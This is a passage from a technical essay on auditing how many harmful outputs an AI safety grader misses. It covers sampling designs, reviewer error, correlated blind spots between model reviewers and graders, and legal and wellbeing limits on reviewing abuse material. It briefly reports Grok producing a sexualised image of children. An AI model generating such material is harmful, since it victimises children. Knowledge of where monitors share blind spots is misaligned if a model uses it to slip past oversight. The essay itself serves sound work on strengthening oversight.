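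Setting α to 0.5 matches the square root in Neyman's formula if the score is a true probability of error. The strata should come from something other than the score. If the strata were the three score bands, the second step would send 90% of the reviews to the lowest band, where failures are least likely.

The next table shows some of their results. Each figure is the mean squared error of a uniform sample divided by the method's, so a figure of 6 means that a uniform sample would need six times as many labels to match the method.

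| Data | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business records | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private business records | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer cases | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit card defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

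The private dataset, with 342,035 records, is the closest to an audit of unflagged outputs. There, the combined method with 500 labels was about as precise as uniform sampling with 3,160. In the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was worse than uniform sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly, but adding strata made it better than uniform sampling.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove when combining strata with importance sampling helps. The combination beats strata alone if weighting by score lowers the variance on average across the strata, even if it raises the variance in some of them. It beats importance sampling alone if removing the differences between strata lowers the variance more than the fixed quotas raise it. Neither condition always holds, and with 2,500 labels on the private data, importance sampling alone was slightly better.

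These gains may be hard to match in an audit. The value of α differed between datasets, and an auditor has to choose it before seeing any labels. The errors also included false alarms, and even in the private data, errors were about 28 times as common as missed failures are among the unflagged outputs in the three-band example. An auditor could choose α using last month's results and give every output a minimum chance of selection.

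Earlier methods adjust each item's chance of being sampled as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein published one for matching records in 2017 and another for very rare classes in 2021. On the handwritten digits, the 2021 method beat the combined one, with figures of 10.3 against 9.0 at 100 labels and 12.8 against 9.3 at 1,400, but the 2021 method needs several rounds of labelling. In 2021 Kossen and colleagues introduced active testing, in which a stand-in model helps choose which test questions to label, and Berrada and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2025.

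Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this approach did no better than uniform sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. The approach gave each question its own weight, and the weights became very large when the stand-in was confident and the tested model was not. Their replacement groups questions by how much the stand-in's answers vary over ten attempts, then samples each group by a modified version of Neyman's formula. This cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, and saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

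The modification adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation so that no group's share of the labels shrinks too far. This suits benchmarks on which models often make mistakes, but with the failure rates in the three-band example, the auditor would review outputs near the threshold at only 1.15 times the rate of those in the lowest band. The most precise design would review them at 44 times the rate.

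## Reviewing the sample without adding new errors

An audit treats the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts sometimes mark a harmless output as a failure or miss a real one. Suppose they review the 15,000 unflagged outputs in the running example, recognise every real failure, and wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless outputs as failures. They will report about 15 false hits, however good the grader is. The table shows what an auditor would conclude by counting every hit as a real failure.

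| Failures the grader missed | Real failures in the sample | False hits | Estimated missed failures | Estimated miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 1,000 | 56% | 0% |
| 200 | 3 | 15 | 1,200 | 60% | 20% |
| 800 | 12 | 15 | 1,800 | 69% | 50% |

The false hits outnumber the real ones in every row, and a perfect grader appears to miss more than half of all failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for Pinterest's estimates of how often users see posts that break its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its hits are false. Unflagged outputs are a harder case because the grader has already removed many of the failures. In the row with 200 missed failures,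 five out of six hits are false.

Overlooking real failures distorts an estimate less than marking good outputs as failures. Reviewers who catch 70% of real failures will understate the number the grader missed by about 30%. Overlooked failures matter more when reviewers find no failures in the sample. If such reviewers find none in 15,000 outputs, the upper bound on missed failures is about 286, instead of the 200 it would be if they caught every failure, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 20% to 26%. Getting back to 20% takes 15,000/0.7, or about 21,400, reviews with no failures found.

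### Hits that turn out to be false

The Kentucky Cancer Registry uses a classifier to find pathology reports that mention a cancer the registry must record. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a new version on about 418,000 reports, and it appeared to miss 478 reportable ones. They read a random 30 of these apparent false negatives and found nothing reportable in 26. If that share held for all 478, the classifier actually missed about 64 reportable reports, though a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from about 18 to 147.

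The mistakes came from the labels, because a single specialist had sorted each report quickly and tried above all not to miss a cancer case. Two other specialists later independently read 600 reports, half labelled reportable and half not, and a third settled their disagreements. They overturned 62 of the 300 "reportable" labels and only one of the 300 "not reportable" labels. Experts who audit a safety grader may also label too many outputs as failures if their instructions stress that no failure must be missed.

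Experts can also be wrong about difficult technical work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with solutions by the specialists who had contributed the problems. At first they marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. After consulting the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and once these were corrected, Astra's answer was right in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

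*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark. In an audit of 98 rejected answers, 86 rejections were due to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. The better the AI system, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are reviewer mistakes. For technical outputs, a second expert should therefore work the problem independently before the auditor counts an output as a missed failure.

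### Why reviewers overlook rare failures

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, in which cutting the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The increase in required evidence was larger when people were told after each trial whether they had been right, probably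 because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

These experiments are an uncertain guide to an audit. In most, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, while 3 failures in 15,000 outputs is 0.02%. The shift grew as targets became rarer, which suggests audit reviewers could do worse. On the other hand, audit reviewers rarely get feedback on each verdict, and smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be too high. The participants also searched images, while audit reviewers mostly read text.

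Reviewers can also drift toward counting too many outputs as failures. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder cases in it. In an audit, that would produce false hits.

### A procedure for the review

1. Write down the standard before the review starts. It should define a failure, give examples from both sides of the line, and state how much of a conversation or agent run the reviewer must read.
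2. Hide the grader's verdicts and scores, and mix flagged and unflagged outputs in random order.
3. Plant some failures that the auditor already knows about, and leave them out of the final estimate.
4. Send every hit to a second reviewer, mixed with outputs that the first reviewer passed. A third reviewer settles disagreements.
5. Decide in advance how to count borderline cases.

Hiding the grader's verdicts matters because reviewers may read an output less carefully if they know it passed. Suppose the grader caught 800 failures and missed 200. If reviewers overlook 30% of each group, the counts are too low but the estimated miss rate is still 20%. If they find every flagged failure and only 70% of the unflagged ones, the estimate falls to about 15%. Some courts have ordered the same kind of blinding in document review.

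Mixing in the flagged outputs also makes failures more common among the outputs reviewers see. In the running example, adding the 1,000 flagged outputs to the 15,000 unflagged ones raises the share of failures from about 0.02% to 5%.

**Planted failures.** *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system airports already use to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The system tells screeners afterwards that the threat was fictitious, and those who score too low must retrain.

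Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets also helps people find real ones. Participants searched for rare letters among similar ones, with extra trials that always contained a target. The extra trials helped them find more of the real targets, from 68% to 76% in one experiment, without more false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, so reviewers may not need feedback on the planted cases.

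When people searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. An auditor who plants only familiar kinds of failure could therefore make reviewers more alert to those failures without helping them spot new ones.

The evidence from other settings is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

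Planting known failures in the sample is still a useful way to measure reviewers' recall. If they find 70 of 100 planted failures, the 95% lower bound on their recall is about 62%, and the auditor would need about 24,000 clean reviews instead of 21,400. If they find 14 of 20, the lower bound is only 49%. The auditor already has confirmed failures from the flagged outputs to plant, but the grader caught those, so they may be easier to spot than the ones it missed. Failures found through user complaints or earlier audits are a better test.

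**Second review.** A second reviewer who knows that a colleague marked an output as a failure may simply agree, so the outputs marked as failures should be mixed with others. Rechecking only the marked failures can only lower the estimate of missed failures, which favours the grader. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for judging medical tests without a perfect reference, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report that retesting only the cases where a new test and the reference disagree gives biased results. One proposed improvement is to also retest some of the cases where they agree.

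Retesting agreements in an audit would mean rereading some cleared outputs, but this rarely helps when failures are uncommon. If the first reviewer overlooked one failure among 15,000 cleared outputs, rereading a random 1,000 of them would have about a 7% chance of including it. Planting known failures in the sample is a way to measure what reviewers overlook with far less effort.

An auditor can also publish the counts from before and after the second review. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* did something similar with a respiratory virus test. A separate laboratory, which did not know the original results, retested the samples on which two methods disagreed. The study reported the retest results but did not use them to change its main figures.

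Dobi and colleagues found that when experts examined the false positives in Pinterest's measurements, few were plainly harmless posts and most were close to the policy line. Pinterest counts these borderline cases as errors, because its measurements are meant to follow the written policy, and uses them to tighten the instructions to its labeller.

Reviewers can mark outputs as borderline, and the audit can then report the miss rate with and without them. Suppose they find 3 clear failures and 5 borderline ones among the 15,000 sampled outputs. The estimate is about 200 missed failures without the borderline cases, a miss rate of 20%, and 533 with them, a miss rate of 40%. Borderline cases among the flagged outputs have to be counted the same way. If 100 of the grader's 200 false alarms were also borderline, then the grader caught 900 failures when borderline cases count, and its miss rate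 is 37% instead of 40%.

### Models as reviewers

Using a language model for the reference review is much cheaper than using people. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold and labelling time about 15-fold. It can also help where the law or concern for reviewers' wellbeing limits who may read an output.

One study compared models with a single trained reviewer who was not a policy expert, scoring both against experts' verdicts in two policy areas. Individual models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below the human's to 8 above. A majority vote of three model calls came close to the human on a combined measure of precision and recall. In one area, though, the vote's false positive rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than the human's, or about 90 extra false hits in a sample of 15,000. These figures come from selected test sets, so the difference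 on ordinary traffic could be smaller.

A model can read a large sample of unflagged outputs, and people can then read only the ones it marks and remove the false hits. If the model marks 1% of harmless outputs, people have about 200 to read from a sample of 20,000. But the model may overlook the same failures as the grader, and nobody would read those.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models err on the same cases by asking them to choose the better of two answers and comparing their choices with trusted labels. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Using a reviewer model from another company may therefore do little to avoid repeating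 the grader's mistakes.

The effect on an audit can be large. If the grader and the reviewer each miss a share q of all failures, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share of the grader's misses that the reviewer also misses = q + ρ(1 − q).

Suppose the grader and the reviewer each miss 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will catch 80% of the failures the grader missed, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it will catch only 35%. An auditor who assumed 80% would plan for 18,750 reviews that find no failures to show that the grader's miss rate is at most 20%. At the 35% catch rate, that sample would only show that the miss rate is at most about 36%. The 0.56 correlation comes from comparing answers, so it is only a rough guide to how often models overlook the same failures.

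A less accurate model can be a better middle stage if its mistakes differ from the grader's. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models. At that correlation, the reviewer in the example would catch about 74% of the grader's misses. A weaker model will probably also mark more harmless outputs as failures, but people can reject those, whereas they never see a failure that both models pass.

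Adding more models of the same kind helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Because their errors were correlated, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People also disagree on some of the questions, but Kohli estimated that difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

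Hands and colleagues' classifier was trained on labels that specialists had made in the same hurried way as its test labels. It agreed with 61 of the 62 "reportable" labels that the careful review overturned. A model trained or instructed on the same standard as the grader could likewise repeat the grader's mistakes.

The auditor should therefore measure the model's recall on failures the grader is known to have missed, and have people read a random sample of the outputs that both the grader and the model passed. If people read 3,000 of those and find no failures, the upper bound of about 1,000 missed failures is weak, but it doesn't depend on the model's recall.

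### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If the auditor knows the reviewers' error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula can estimate the elusion rate from the share of the sample they mark as failures, as it corrects a grader's flagged share. Suppose reviewers mark 18 of the 15,000 outputs as failures, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 70%. The corrected estimate is about 286 missed failures. It doubles to about 570 if the false positive rate is really 0.08%, and falls to zero if it is 0.12%. Estimating the false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points would require reviewing about 96,000 outputs that the auditor already knows to be harmless. Reviewing the 18 marked outputs again takes far less work.

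An early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the survey estimated, after correction, that 1.2% of people had been infected. The test's false positive rate was about 0.5%, but could have been from 0.2% to 1.2%. One reanalysis estimated that between 0% and 2.1% of people had been infected.

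Corrections based on small samples of labels can be just as imprecise. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) examined an automatic scorer that marked unsupported claims in chatbots' answers 11.3 percentage points more often under one prompt than under another. Correcting this with 48 labelled answers for each prompt gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used human reviews to correct a model's labels on 2,977 UK police logs. The correction lowered every estimate, but the intervals for rarer kinds of vulnerability stayed wide.

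The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for all outputs. The scorer in Crayton's study wrongly marked 2.6% of sound answers under one prompt and 33.3% under another, though its overall score looked good. An auditor who compares two months or two languages should check the reviewers' error rates in each.

The audit's own results can put an upper bound on the reviewers' false positive rate without extra labels. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, assumed that every positive result might be false to get an upper bound on how often the test was wrong about healthy people. Similarly, if reviewers mark only 3 of 15,000 outputs as failures, their false positive rate on that sample is at most about 0.05%, even if all three are false positives.

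Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe other methods that combine several imperfect reviews, including a composite reference, which applies a fixed rule to several verdicts, and panels of experts who decide together. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of failures and wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent. Counting an output as a failure if either reviewer marks it raises recall to 91% but doubles the false hits in the sample to about 30. Requiring both to mark it removes nearly all the false hits but lowers recall to 49%. The rule should leave out the grader's verdict, or the audit would partly check the grader against itself.

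Latent class analysis treats no verdict as the truth. It uses how often several reviewers agree and disagree to estimate the share of failures and each reviewer's error rates together. The simplest version needs at least three reviewers and assumes that their errors are independent among failures, and separately among harmless outputs. Ignoring a dependence between tests can bias the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence (*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*).

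Suppose an audit sample contains 100 failures, and three model reviewers all recognise the same 70 and pass the same 30. Their verdicts agree perfectly, so the analysis would estimate 70 failures and a recall of 100% for each model. More complex versions of the analysis allow for shared errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that versions with different assumptions can fit the same data well and still give different estimates. Planting failures of the kind the models overlook would reveal the problem, if the auditor already knows of some.

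## Legal and wellbeing limits on reading harmful outputs

So far, every calculation has assumed that experts can read each output they sample. Sometimes the law or a customer's contract forbids it, and sometimes a reviewer cannot bear to read more of the same material. An unread output might be a failure, and when failures are rare, a few of these can affect the estimate more than thousands of completed reviews.

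### Abuse images and the law on possession

Sexual images of children are the hardest case because possessing them is a crime. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 2252A makes knowing possession punishable by up to ten years in prison for a first offence, or 20 if the child is under 12. The law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and it has no exception for audits. Someone who held fewer than three images has a defence, but only if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. The statute covers images and video but not text, so it affects an audit of an image generator far more than an audit of a text-only chatbot.

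Image generators in public use produce such material. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes a post from the account of xAI's chatbot Grok acknowledging that it had generated and shared a sexualised image of two young girls on 28 December 2025.

A second statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires online providers to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know of it. Providers do not have to search for it, but an audit can give them that knowledge. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the industry group Tech Coalition, explains that companies must also report illegal content that surfaces during red-teaming. The group's template for these reports includes a notice to investigators that there is no typical suspect or victim. That template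 would be wrong for an audit of ordinary traffic, which usually involves a real user.

In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn describes testers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law against possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal law. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for red-teaming, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". A safe harbor written for red-teaming might not cover people who read users' outputs, so an auditor would need to check its wording.

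The rules also differ between countries. The US Constitution limits some prosecutions over computer-generated images (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*). British law bans AI-generated abuse images even when the child is invented. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two systems. A company whose reviewers in both countries share one sample should follow the stricter law.

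### Britain's scheme for authorised testing

In November 2025 a Home Office minister wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether AI could produce child abuse images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). He was explaining a change, now part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, that lets ministers write regulations giving authorised testers a defence. Possible testers include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks down abuse images online, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

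The defence can also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and possession of advice on abusing children. Such advice can be plain text, so the scheme matters to chatbot auditors too.

The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but no one can test under it until ministers write the regulations, get Parliament's approval and authorise individual testers. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the regulations can attach conditions and make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is helping to design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. AISI expects ministers to authorise only a small number of organisations, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

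It is unclear whether an audit of users' outputs would qualify. The Act defines testing as checking whether a technology can be used to create prohibited material, whereas an auditor estimates how often a grader missed such material. Hanson's letter lists the need to see when safeguards fail as one reason for the change, which favours including audits. An auditor who applies should still ask for an authorisation that names logged outputs.

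### Secrets, privacy and contracts

The US government has long interpreted the Atomic Energy Act to mean that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A reviewer without security clearance may therefore be unable to lawfully judge an output on the subject, and probably wouldn't know whether the design was correct. Export rules also limit who can review outputs, because showing some technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States.

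Privacy law usually allows reviewers to read outputs but restricts how they do it. European law requires a company to have a legal basis for reading people's conversations and to use no more personal data than it needs, with stricter rules for subjects such as health. Users can also ask the company to delete their data, sometimes before reviewers reach it.

Contracts can impose stricter limits. Some business customers pay for a service that stores none of their outputs, so those outputs never enter the sampling frame. Others allow storage but forbid human reading. The auditor knows about these restrictions before drawing the sample, and can therefore put the affected outputs in a separate stratum and report its size. Outputs that contain abuse images or weapon designs can't be identified until a person or program examines them, so the auditor discovers those gaps only after drawing the sample.

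### Harm to reviewers

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by people who had moderated its content in the United States. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder or related conditions could receive up to $50,000 in damages. Facebook also agreed to mute videos by default, show them in black and white, and offer weekly counselling to moderators who saw graphic material every day.

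Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have sued Meta and Sama, the contractor that employed them. A psychiatrist examined 144 of the 185 claimants, and their lawyers filed the results in December 2024. He diagnosed PTSD in all 144 and classed 81% of the cases as severe or extremely severe. The claimants had volunteered for the assessment as part of a legal claim and there was no comparison group, so the figures do not show how common PTSD is among moderators generally. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the claims to proceed, rejecting Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear them.

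People who label data for AI companies have reported similar harm. A *TIME* investigation in January 2023 described Kenyan workers, also employed by Sama, who labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train a filter. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the target was 70. Less is known about red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues argued in 2025 that red-teamers face a distinct strain because they write the abusive side of a conversation, but they based this largely on comparisons with other jobs, such as acting and war photography. Moderators are a closer comparison for audit reviewers, who only read.

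An audit of unflagged outputs exposes reviewers to much less harmful material than moderation does. If the grader in the running example missed 200 failures, a random sample of 15,000 unflagged outputs would contain about three. Most of the exposure comes from the flagged outputs that the auditor mixes in to keep reviewers alert. Adding all 1,000 means reading 800 confirmed failures, many for the second time. Adding a random 100 would cut that to about 80, though it would also lower the share of failures in what reviewers see from about 5% to 0.5%.

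Sampling more heavily where the grader's scores were high also exposes reviewers to more harmful outputs. In the earlier example with three score bands, the score-weighted sample of 6,000 outputs would contain about 17 missed failures, compared with about six in an equally precise uniform sample of about 37,000. The reviews saved by weighting are mostly of harmless outputs. Many outputs just under the threshold will also be unpleasant to read even though they are not failures. The auditor should divide that band among several reviewers and mix it with outputs from the other bands.

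### Protecting reviewers without losing accuracy

The best-tested protections are for images. In a 2019 experiment with content reviewers at Google, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan found that showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional effect on reviewers, but blurring them completely made the work difficult. Das, Dang and Lease reported in 2020 that interactive blurring, which lets moderators uncover parts of an image when they need to, reduced the emotional effect without making moderators slower or less accurate.

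These results may not carry over to an audit, where one overlooked failure can change the conclusion. Greyscale could hide blood, for example. An auditor can check by planting known failures and comparing how many of them reviewers find with and without the protection. Text has no equivalent of greyscale, but a language model could summarise each output so that reviewers open the full text only when they need to. They would then miss any failure the summary left out.

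Companies also limit daily hours, rotate staff between kinds of material and provide counsellors. These are sensible precautions, but there is little controlled evidence on how many hours are safe or how often to rotate staff. An audit can spread the work over more days because nobody is waiting for a decision on each output.

Reviewers should also be free to stop reading a distressing output. The auditor should pass any skipped output to a colleague who has agreed to read such material, so that it does not go unread.

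### What unread outputs do to the estimate

Suppose the auditor draws 15,000 unflagged outputs. Reviewers cannot read 75 of them (0.5%) and find no failures in the rest. If all 75 are harmless, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 20%. If all 75 are failures, each represents 66.6 unflagged outputs, so the grader missed about 4,995 failures. It caught 800, which makes the miss rate 86%. Allowing for sampling error raises the upper bound to about 88%, and the 14,925 completed reviews can't narrow this range.

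The range is wide because the tolerated elusion rate is low. A miss rate of 20% corresponds to about three failures in the sample, and 75 is 25 times as many. Counting even one unread output as a possible failure raises the upper bound from 20% to 28%.

Auditors can underestimate the miss rate if they drop unread outputs from the calculation or replace each one with a fresh draw. Both methods assume that unread outputs are failures no more often than the rest, but an output that a reviewer may not legally keep, or cannot bear to finish, is far more likely to be a failure than an ordinary one. Suppose 9 of the 75 unread outputs are failures, which corresponds to about 600 missed failures and a true miss rate of 43%. Dropping all 75 leaves 14,925 clean reviews and an upper bound of about 20% on the miss rate. Replacing them gives 15,000 clean reviews and about the same bound. Drawing more replacements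 would lower the bound further without changing the true rate.

The next table compares ways of handling the 75 outputs when 9 of them are failures. It leaves out sampling error.

| Treatment | Estimated missed failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or replace all 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Count all 75 as possible failures | 0 to 4,995 | 0% to 86% |
| Hash matching recognises 2 | 133 to 4,995 | 14% to 86% |
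| A model reviewer recognises 6 and clears the rest | 400 | 33% |
| An authorised body reads all 75 | 600 | 43% |

**Hash matching.** A program can compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images without anyone viewing it. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes such a scan for travellers' phones. The scan takes about 15 seconds and alerts the border officer to a match without showing the image. But it finds only images already in the police database, and AI systems mostly produce new ones. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with about 13 the year before. A match confirms a failure and raises the lower end of the range, but an output without a match may still be harmful.

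Other tools try to recognise images that nobody has catalogued. If Parliament approves, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, will require large platforms to use them on publicly shared content from February 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Like any grader, these tools can miss images and raise false alarms, so an auditor would have to treat them as model reviewers.

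**Model reviewers.** A model can read material that a contract bars people, but not software, from reading, and it spares human reviewers from seeing it. It does not solve the problem of possession, because the company still holds the file. Its recall is also hard to measure, since testing it with planted abuse images would mean possessing more of them. The Tech Coalition describes using lawful proxies where direct testing is impossible, but a model's recall on proxies may differ from its recall on real abuse images. In the table, the model's three misses lower the estimated miss rate by 10 percentage points, and the auditors would not know the estimate was too low.

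**Authorised bodies.** Only people who may lawfully read the outputs can settle the question. They could give the auditor a single count without sending any images or secrets. If they have time to read only some of the outputs, they should choose them at random. Reading 25 of the 75 would triple the weight of each output read, to about 200. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed the same approach for postal surveys in 1946. They suggested interviewing a random subset of non-respondents in person and weighting up their answers, instead of assuming that non-respondents resembled everyone else.

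When nobody may read some of the outputs, the auditor can report them as a separate stratum. In the example, the report would give an upper bound of 20% on the share of failures missed among the readable outputs and say that about 5,000 others, or 0.5% of the unflagged outputs, are unexamined. The caught failures must be divided the same way. If 100 of the 800 caught failures were abuse images, they belong in the unread stratum, and the upper bound for readable outputs becomes 200 missed failures out of 900, or 22%.

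The range also depends on which sampled outputs go unread. In the three-band design, each sampled output near the threshold represents about 7.3 outputs, so ten unread ones would add at most 73 possible missed failures. A single unread output in the lowest band could add 323. If the auditor can send only a few outputs to an authorised body, those with the largest weights should go first, but their results can't be generalised to the other unread outputs.

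Companies may have to hand over or delete an illegal file soon after finding it. Before the review starts, the auditor should therefore set up a log that records each sampled output's identifier, stratum, sampling weight and, if it went unread, the reason, but none of its content. The auditor can then include the output in the calculation even after the file is gone, and can publish how many outputs went unread for each reason.

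## How courts and lawyers test for missed documents

Lawyers also have to estimate how many relevant documents they missed among those nobody has read, and judges have ruled on how they should do it. In discovery, each side in a US civil lawsuit must search its own files for documents the other side has asked for. The receiving side cannot see what the search left out.

People are poor judges of how much their searches miss. In 1985 Blair and Maron asked lawyers and paralegals to search the files from a lawsuit over a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the results looked good to anyone who read only those.

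Reviewers can rarely read every document. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one person reading 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million. Most large reviews therefore use software that ranks documents. Lawyers give it a few relevant examples, and it scores the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents and mark each one relevant or not, and the software uses their decisions to rank the rest again. This repeats until few relevant documents turn up. In that study, reviewers stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in each of three consecutive batches of 200.

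The elusion test estimates the elusion rate from a random sample of the documents that nobody read. Lawyers then compute

recall = marked relevant / (marked relevant + unread × elusion rate),

where "marked relevant" and "unread" are numbers of documents. This is the calculation used earlier for a grader's recall, with the reviewers' "relevant" pile in place of the caught failures.

### The documents that reviewers wrongly cleared

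The formula leaves out documents that people read and marked not relevant. ACEDS illustrates the effect with a hypothetical review of 5,000,000 documents, in which an expert checks a random sample from each of three piles.

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
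| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion sample alone gives a recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. All three samples together show that the review found 225,000 of about 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second pile, because correcting only the mistakes in the "relevant" pile would lower recall from 76% to 74%.

By the same figures, the reviewers missed far more relevant documents than the software did. The software put about 525,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents (87%) in front of a reviewer, but the reviewers recognised only 225,000 of those (43%). With the same reviewers, better software or reading further down the ranking would have raised recall only slightly.

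Reviewers do miss many relevant documents, though the 40% error rate in the "not relevant" pile is invented and may seem extreme. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites an experiment in which human reviewers found 25% to 80% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59%. ACEDS suggests several causes, including instructions that change during the review, staff turnover, and new documents unlike those the reviewers started with.

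Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, similarly distinguish between two kinds of rules for when to stop reading. Some assume that every decision by the review team is correct, and others assume this only for decisions on the sample. The elusion formula is the first kind, because it treats both of the reviewers' piles as correct.

Lawyers also use "elusion test" for samples from two different piles of documents. ACEDS samples only unread documents. A 2023 court order, discussed below, defines the pile as the documents that the search terms did not match plus those that people had read and marked not relevant. In the ACEDS example, that larger pile would hold 4,750,000 documents, 8% of them relevant, and the test would give a recall of about 40%. Anyone who receives an elusion-based recall figure should therefore ask which documents the sample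 came from.

### Comparisons on real documents

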